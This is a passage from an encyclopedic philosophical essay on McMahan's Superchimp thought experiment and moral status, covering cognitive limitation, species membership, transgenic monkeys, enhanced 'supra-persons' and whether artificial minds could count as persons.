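In reply, McMahan questions whether all human beings are directed towards rationality as a seed is directed towards becoming a plant. Perhaps those with normal genes are, even if something has blocked the action of those genes. But a human fetus might lack some of the genes for a rational brain. A therapy might supply them, but it might do the same for an animal, as it does for the Superchimp. Kumar can still say that the fetus is missing something it ought to have. That claim rests entirely on the norm for the species, though, and McMahan's original question was why a norm that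 an individual can never meet should determine what others owe her.

To defend a rule that protects all human beings, Kumar also compares it with rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences even when breaking one would do more good. The importance of self-governed lives could justify such a rule, even though some of those it protects will never govern themselves. The difficulty of measuring anyone's capacities gives this idea some practical support, because it is a reason to protect people whose minds may have been misjudged. That reason applies to apes as well.

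### Martians and special relations

A parent owes more to her own child than to a stranger's, and perhaps human beings owe more to one another than to animals for a similar reason. McMahan accepts that some relations create moral reasons, but only for those in the relation. He therefore asks what Martians would owe to people with radical cognitive limitation. If sharing our species were the only reason to protect these people more than animals with similar minds, Martians could treat them as we may treat those animals. Most people find this hard to accept. In *Animals*, McMahan argues that, to be consistent, we must accept that we owe an animal with a comparable mind at least as much as we think Martians would owe such a person because of what she is like.

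McMahan also doubts that sharing a species is an important relation. Unlike the relation of parent to child, it is not personal, and it involves no values that these people could share. He thinks it most resembles belonging to the same race, which almost nobody now accepts as a ground for favouritism. In 1996, he said it would be unwise to be dogmatic about this and allowed that the relation might justify some priority. By 2005 he was more sceptical. He granted that loyalty to our species might lead us to look after its most vulnerable members, but thought the animals it harmed far outnumbered the people it helped.

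Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2018) defends the moral importance of simply being human and rejects the comparison with racism. Such a view can accommodate the intact Superchimp, since it can allow that other things matter too. The Martians pose a greater problem. If they have the same reason to protect human beings as we do, defenders of the view must explain why membership of our species should matter to them. If they do not, the view gives human beings only the limited protection that comes from a special relation.

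### How far the two groups should converge

McMahan concludes that the treatment of people with radical cognitive limitation and of animals with comparable minds should converge. The philosophers who first compared the two groups mostly wanted to help animals. According to McMahan, they took it as fixed that sacrificing people with radical cognitive limitation is wrong, and used this to criticise common beliefs about animals. McMahan treats beliefs about both groups as open to revision. In his 1996 article, he argues that the constraints on how we treat animals should become stronger, while some of the constraints on how we treat these people may become weaker.

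The balance depends on whether the issue is suffering or killing. In *Animals*, McMahan argues that intense suffering is almost equally bad whoever undergoes it, so most of the change in that case should be in how people treat animals. In the later *Suffering and Moral Status*, he considers whether most animals have an intermediate status that makes their suffering matter less than a person's. He thinks people should become much more reluctant to kill animals and somewhat less certain that killing a person with radical cognitive limitation is as wrong as killing anyone else.

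McMahan still thinks everyone has a reason to take special care of these people, out of respect for their families' love and commitment. Unlike a reason based on a shared species, this one applies to Martians too. People have a similar reason to be careful with each other's pets, though he thinks it is much weaker because a pet matters less to its owner than a child does to a parent. But this is a reason to protect a child for her parents' sake, and parents usually want others to protect her for her own. Respect for families also gives others little reason to take special care of someone who has no family left.

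Some philosophers would sooner give up moral individualism than accept this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kittay as someone who thinks no argument should persuade us that it is acceptable to perform painful, dangerous experiments on people who can neither consent to them nor benefit from them. McMahan thinks even a conviction this firm is open to criticism when it conflicts with others. Both positions are reasonable. His argument shows that several common beliefs are inconsistent, but someone more certain of human equality than of moral individualism can restore consistency by rejecting moral individualism.

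### A shared human life

Kittay and several philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein think McMahan has misunderstood what it means to be human. For Kittay, belonging to our species means taking part in a form of life, with its own interests, hopes, fears and ways of knowing other people. Stephen Mulhall writes that to see someone as human is to see her as a fellow creature, and that our concept of a person grows out of this. Cora Diamond says that a human being is someone with "a human life to lead", even if that person never uses reason. None of them thinks we must find some valuable property in a person before we can know that she matters.

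McMahan answers that people with the most severe limitations do not share our language or culture. If less demanding ways of taking part in the common life are enough, many animals qualify. He quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who described the two dogs he and his partner adopted as their "surrogate children", and he mentions guide dogs, which do useful work in human society. Mulhall also includes people whom misfortune has shut out of the common life. McMahan objects that if sharing that life is what matters, it should not matter why someone cannot share it.

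He then considers whether these people belong to our common life simply because we regard them as belonging. If so, they would have had a lower moral status when societies hid them away in institutions, which is plainly wrong. Diamond could reply that those societies failed to see the human beings in front of them. This seems right, but McMahan will ask what they failed to see, other than a member of the species or a being with feelings and needs. Diamond denies that there has to be a further answer, and here the two sides disagree about what counts as an explanation in ethics.

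If the Superchimp grew up among people, it could share far more of their life than many human beings can. Mulhall's fellow creatures include those who "have already shared" in the common life, so if he counted the Superchimp as a fellow creature at all, he would have some reason to keep doing so after the brain damage.

### Beings that could have been persons

Shelly Kagan suggests in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016) that most people who seem to favour their own species really care about persons, including those who could have been persons but are not. He calls this view modal personism. A man with radical cognitive limitation could have been a person if his brain had developed differently, whereas a dog could not. The man might therefore have a higher status than the dog, though perhaps not as high as a person's. The view explains much of what people believe about such humans and animals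 without treating species as important in itself.

Kagan's appeal to modal personhood faces the same difficulty as the Individual Possibility Account of misfortune. If the possibility of receiving the Superchimp's therapy counts, every chimpanzee is a modal person. Kagan needs a narrower sense of "could have been" that excludes chimpanzees but not human beings whose condition is genetic. Appealing to what is normal for a species would do this, but it would also make species important again, which he wants to avoid.

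### The Superchimp before and after

The table applies these views to the Superchimp. Its entries are inferred from the views, not taken from their defenders, except for those on the Superchimp's capacities before the damage.

| What gives a being high status | Before the brain damage | After the brain damage |
|---|---|---|
| Its present capacities | A person's status | An ordinary chimpanzee's status |
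| The highest capacities it has had | A person's status | A person's status |
| Being human, and nothing else | An ordinary chimpanzee's status | An ordinary chimpanzee's status |
| Either being human or having a person's capacities now | A person's status | An ordinary chimpanzee's status |
| Being a person, or to a lesser degree having been able to be one | A person's status | More than a being that could never have been a person, perhaps less than a person |

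McMahan's verdict on the damaged animal is not obvious. In 1996, he wrote that a being's rank depends on the highest capacities it reaches, so Russell does not become a lower being when he has a stroke. In 2008, McMahan said that a being's moral claims can outlast the capacities it once needed to have them, and can even outlast its death. This would give the Superchimp some lasting protection.

But the claims that survive might belong to the earlier self. Kumar describes McMahan's view of a woman who asks, while still a person, that doctors let her die if she develops dementia. Later she is no longer a person and wants to live. McMahan gives priority to her earlier wishes because they concern the dominant part of her life. By the same reasoning, the intact Superchimp could perhaps forbid or permit the surgeon to take its heart after the damage, although a ten-year-old's decision would carry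 less authority than an adult's.

Someone who thinks that past capacities preserve a person's status must protect both the Superchimp and a child who suffered the same damage. To let the surgeon kill only the Superchimp, one needs another reason to protect the child, such as her species, her family or the adult mind she would have developed.

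## Enhanced animals, enhanced people and artificial minds

### Whether to enhance a chimpanzee at all

In his 2009 paper on cognitive enhancement, McMahan argues that there is no significant reason to enhance an animal for its own sake, and hardly anybody believes there is a strong one. But if losing a mind like a child's leaves the Superchimp badly off, then giving a chimpanzee such a mind seems to be a great benefit, and anyone who could do it would seem to have a strong reason to.

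McMahan's argument relies on time-relative interests. A chimpanzee's mind is so unlike a ten-year-old child's that very little would connect the animal to its enhanced future self. The chimpanzee therefore has little time-relative interest now in living the enhanced life, even though that life might be far better.

Suppose the rest of a chimpanzee's life is worth 20 to it without the therapy and 100 with it, so that the therapy is worth 80 over its life as a whole. Suppose also that its connection to its ordinary future self is 40 per cent of full strength, and its connection to its enhanced self is 10 per cent. Discounted by these percentages, its present interest in the ordinary future is 8 and its interest in the enhanced future is 10, so its interest in receiving the therapy is only 2. If the weaker connection were 5 per cent, its interest in the enhanced future would fall to 5, and it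 would have a stronger interest in staying as it is. McMahan does not draw this last conclusion, but his method of discounting allows it.

The interests the animal will have later do not justify the therapy. An unenhanced chimpanzee never develops a strong interest in having a child's mind, because that mind remains just as remote from its own throughout its life. Appealing to later interests does work for many injuries before birth. For example, someone who damages a fetus's leg frustrates the strong interests of the person who later limps.

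Once the therapy has worked, however, the Superchimp has a close connection to its own future as a thinking being, so it has a strong interest in keeping its mind. McMahan's account therefore seems to give people little reason to create a Superchimp but a strong reason not to damage one.

The argument is less convincing if the therapy consists of a hundred small treatments. McMahan says that the starting and finishing minds are discontinuous whether the change comes from enhancement or from ordinary growth. That is true of the whole process, but at each stage the animal would be closely connected to the slightly cleverer self that the next treatment would produce, and so would have some interest in that treatment.

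McMahan expects nearly everyone to welcome his conclusion about animals. But the same reasoning applies to a human fetus that will have radical cognitive limitation unless doctors treat it. The psychological connection between the fetus and the adult with ordinary capacities it could become would be just as weak, so the doctors have only a weak reason to treat it for its own sake. The reason not to cause such a limitation in a healthy fetus is only somewhat stronger. McMahan finds these results highly counterintuitive.

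McMahan therefore looks for an impersonal reason, one that does not depend on what is better for any particular person. Suppose a woman can have a child now who will have radical cognitive limitation, or wait a few months and have a different child with an ordinary mind. If the first child's life would be worth living, having that child now wrongs nobody by making them worse off, yet most people think she has a strong reason to wait. McMahan concludes that there is an equally strong reason of the same kind to treat the fetus, since waiting and treatment both mean that someone will live with ordinary capacities rather than very limited ones. He leaves open whether this reason applies only if the fetus will live, in which case it would not also count against abortion.

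If it is impersonally better for a life to have higher capacities, that should be true of a chimpanzee's life as well as a human's. McMahan has argued, partly with the Superchimp, against the view that each species has its own proper level, so he can't consistently use that view to limit the principle to humans. He leaves the problem unresolved. An impersonal reason is also a strange reason to help chimpanzees, because it would be satisfied equally well if a human child were born in place of a chimpanzee. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to doubt the impersonal principle, and therefore McMahan's explanation of why doctors should treat the fetus.

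### Monkeys with human genes

Nobody has made anything like a Superchimp, but researchers in China have put human genes into monkeys to study how the human brain evolved. In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019) used a virus to insert a human gene that affects brain development. They produced 11 transgenic monkeys, including fetuses, and five survived infancy. The monkeys' brains matured late, as human brains do. The grey matter of the cortex reached its greatest volume an average of about 164 days later than in ordinary monkeys.

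In a memory test, the monkeys had to remember the colour and shape of an image for up to 32 seconds. The transgenic monkeys did better and responded faster. Their brains ended up no larger, and Shi and colleagues found no difference in everyday behaviour such as feeding, grooming and sleep. They call the cognitive results preliminary. The comparison was imperfect, because the transgenic monkeys were delivered about a week early and three of the five survivors came from twin pregnancies.

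Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, produced 15 transgenic macaques carrying a gene that only humans have. Eight were born alive, and the team scanned the brains of four as they grew. These brains also developed slowly. At three to four years old, the transgenic monkeys took longer than ordinary ones to pick food out of small holes, but at seven to eight they were faster and succeeded more often. They were also less likely to reach straight for food behind a transparent barrier, which suggests better self-control.

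These are modest changes in memory and movement. Neither team tested for self-consciousness or the ability to act for reasons, which matter for McMahan's threshold. In *After many a summer dies the swan*, a commentary on the first experiment, Wu (2019) asks how many genes one would have to replace before a chimpanzee could ride a subway train without causing a panic. He points out that counting the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes cannot answer this.

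On McMahan's view, a human gene does not raise a monkey's moral status unless it gives the monkey a different kind of mind. Sarah Chan made a similar point in a 2019 talk that mentioned "super chimps". She argued that if species membership is unimportant to moral status, crossing a species boundary should not change that status either. But if an experiment produced a monkey with the mind of a person, McMahan's Two-Tier account would forbid killing it for its brain tissue, as both teams did with some of their animals. Such research could therefore make its own methods impermissible if it succeeded. For great apes, the objection may apply even before an experiment produces such a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* describes an argument that apes are already close enough to being persons to rule out most experiments that mix human cells into them.

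### Beings above us

If a chimpanzee could gain a higher moral status by acquiring a better mind, perhaps a human being could too. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", genetically enhanced beings whose psychological capacities are further above ours than ours are above those of the highest animals. They also live longer and can have much greater well-being.

McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that it is permissible to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about 1,000 others from being murdered. He then finds it plausible that one could kill a person to save somewhat fewer supra-persons, perhaps 950 or 900. Justifying the killing of one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. Protection might rise in proportion to capacity, but McMahan also suggests that there could be a second threshold, with all supra-persons above it equally protected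 and all ordinary persons below it equally protected.

His figures imply surprisingly strong protection for ordinary people. Most people would let the surgeon kill a chimpanzee to save a single human life. If the gap between supra-persons and us were like the gap between us and chimpanzees, we might expect it to be permissible to kill a person to save a single supra-person. The figures may not even show a difference in status. Since supra-persons have longer and better lives to lose, saving 900 of them might do as much good as saving a thousand of us.

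For McMahan, the example bears on whether people with radical cognitive limitation are our equals. If supra-persons would have no higher moral status than we do, then an enormous difference in cognitive capacity can leave status unchanged. This supports the belief that people with radical cognitive limitation are our equals. But they would then also be the equals of supra-persons, even though the difference in capacity would be more than twice as great. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has some reason to think that status depends on capacity.

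Allen Buchanan objects that improving the capacities people already have would produce an enhanced person, "not a new kind of being". People already differ widely in their ability to reason, and hardly anyone thinks the better reasoners have a higher moral status. McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about this, but replies that enhancement might also produce new capacities. Self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged from combined improvements in capacities that animals already had, and the same could happen again.

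McMahan offers two examples of capacities that we lack and that would matter in this way, though such capacities are hard to imagine. The first is a strong kind of free will, which many people think sets human beings apart from animals but which many philosophers think we do not have. Supra-persons might have it. They might also be able to experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he thinks the idea of a single threshold, with all of us just above it and all animals below, is "too congenial to be true".

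David DeGrazia thinks large enough differences of degree might be sufficient for a difference in moral status. He imagines people in the year 2145 who are consistently impartial, almost never weak-willed and quick to reach correct moral judgments under stress. They might regard us as too unreliable to count as full moral agents, much as we regard a well-trained dog, which is only slightly accountable for its behaviour. DeGrazia concludes that if persons have a higher status than animals, these beings have about as strong a claim to a higher status than persons. He is inclined to give up levels of status altogether and explain differences in treatment by differences in interests. In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), he reports Buchanan's answer that status has a threshold, which a being crosses by being accountable for reasons. On this view, we are already over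 the threshold, however much more accountable someone else became.

Thomas Douglas points out that giving up the idea of levels of moral status would not necessarily protect us, because enhanced beings with more and stronger interests could still be owed more than we are. He adds that our wish to avoid being outranked is no evidence about what moral status depends on. Nicholas Agar thinks it would be wrong to create beings of higher status, but Douglas disagrees in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012). In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015), he argues that the possible harms are a stronger reason against enhancement than the usual objections, though not an obviously decisive one.

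### Persons without feelings

If a chimpanzee can become a person by acquiring the right capacities, perhaps a machine can too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that this is possible in principle, but they start from John Rawls's political philosophy rather than from enhanced animals. For Rawls, someone is a full and equal member of society because they have two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which involves understanding and acting on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good.

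Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither of Rawls's two moral powers requires sentience, by which they mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A machine that felt nothing could therefore be a person with valid claims of its own. One could exclude such machines by also requiring sentience, but Rawls wanted an account that people could share despite deep disagreements about religion and metaphysics. Such people also disagree about whether a machine can be conscious.

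Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that today's AI systems have the two powers, or that future systems will develop them unless they are designed to. The powers must also persist. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. If artificial persons become possible, they tentatively favour recognising them while rethinking what natural and artificial persons would owe one another. They doubt that human rights could simply be extended to beings with such different forms of identity, conditions of survival and motives for cooperation.

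Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account has the uncomfortable implication that a machine without feelings could meet Rawls's condition for full membership, while the people McMahan writes about, who have radical cognitive limitations but can suffer, would not. Others might still have strong duties to these people, and the account does not deny that sentience matters. But many readers will see the implication as a reason to reject the account. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider that response defensible, and one of them had briefly supported it before.

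McMahan's own account is harder to extend to a machine that can never be conscious. The part about interests does not apply to such a machine, and the part about respect for persons rests on capacities such as self-consciousness, which seem to require consciousness too. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, cites McMahan and starts from a similar division, but argues that there could be autonomous beings who deserve respect even though nothing is good or bad for them. An ordinary chimpanzee, by contrast, has interests but lacks the autonomy of a person.

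Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, argues that a being must be conscious to have moral status, but need not be capable of pleasure or suffering. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, thinks we should take seriously the view that moral considerability depends on what a mind can do and may not require consciousness. Shepherd, in *Non-human moral status*, argues that the belief that consciousness is necessary for moral status is not secure enough to guide policy.

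The Superchimp case cannot settle this disagreement. The chimpanzee is conscious before the therapy, during its years with a child's mind and after the brain damage. If its moral status rises and falls, something other than whether it is conscious must explain the change, which gives some support to Levy's focus on what minds can do. But the chimpanzee never has those higher capacities without being conscious, so the example gives no evidence that they would matter on their own.

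### What a machine has in common with the Superchimp

If the Superchimp has the status of a person, then a being can have that status even if it isn't human and engineers gave it its mind. A conscious machine with the same capacities would have a strong claim to the same status. This conclusion about machines is an inference from McMahan's example, which concerns only animals.

In practice, it would be much harder to know whether a machine had such a mind. McMahan stipulates what the Superchimp's mind is like, and a real Superchimp would have a living brain much like ours. A machine might have been designed to talk as if it had feelings. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the resulting dilemma. People may sacrifice real human interests for nothing if they give full rights to machines that are not persons, but they may commit wrongs comparable to slavery and murder if they deny rights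 to machines that are. He recommends not building systems whose moral status is so uncertain. A similar uncertainty makes it hard to apply McMahan's category of radical cognitive limitation to actual patients, but his recommendation can't help there because the patients already exist.

McMahan's account might give little protection to a clearly conscious machine if its mind did not last. In his 2021 chapter on suffering, McMahan discusses "unconnected individuals", who are conscious but have very low psychological capacities, and finds it plausible that there is less reason to spare them suffering than to spare a person the same suffering. A conscious program that ran briefly and kept no memories might be in a similar position, while one that remembered its past and planned its future would have much more at stake.

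It would be even harder to judge whether a machine is unfortunate. A machine has no species, so the Species Norm Account offers no standard unless one treats a product line as a species. McMahan's Native Potential Account already lacks a clear boundary between native and outside potential in animals. The boundary is even less clear in machines, because designers supply all of a machine's capacities and can often improve its performance just by giving it more computing power. If this room for improvement counts as unrealised potential, almost every conscious machine is unfortunate, but if it doesn't, it is hard to say what native potential a machine has.

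The part of McMahan's account that concerns the past is easier to apply. Suppose a conscious machine has the mind of a ten-year-old child for several years, and its owners then reduce that mind to a much simpler one to save money. If the machine is still the same individual, it has lost what the Superchimp lost, and it seems unfortunate for the same reason. But if the owners kept a copy of the earlier mind and later run it on another computer while the damaged machine continues to operate, it is unclear whether they have restored the individual they damaged or created a new one.
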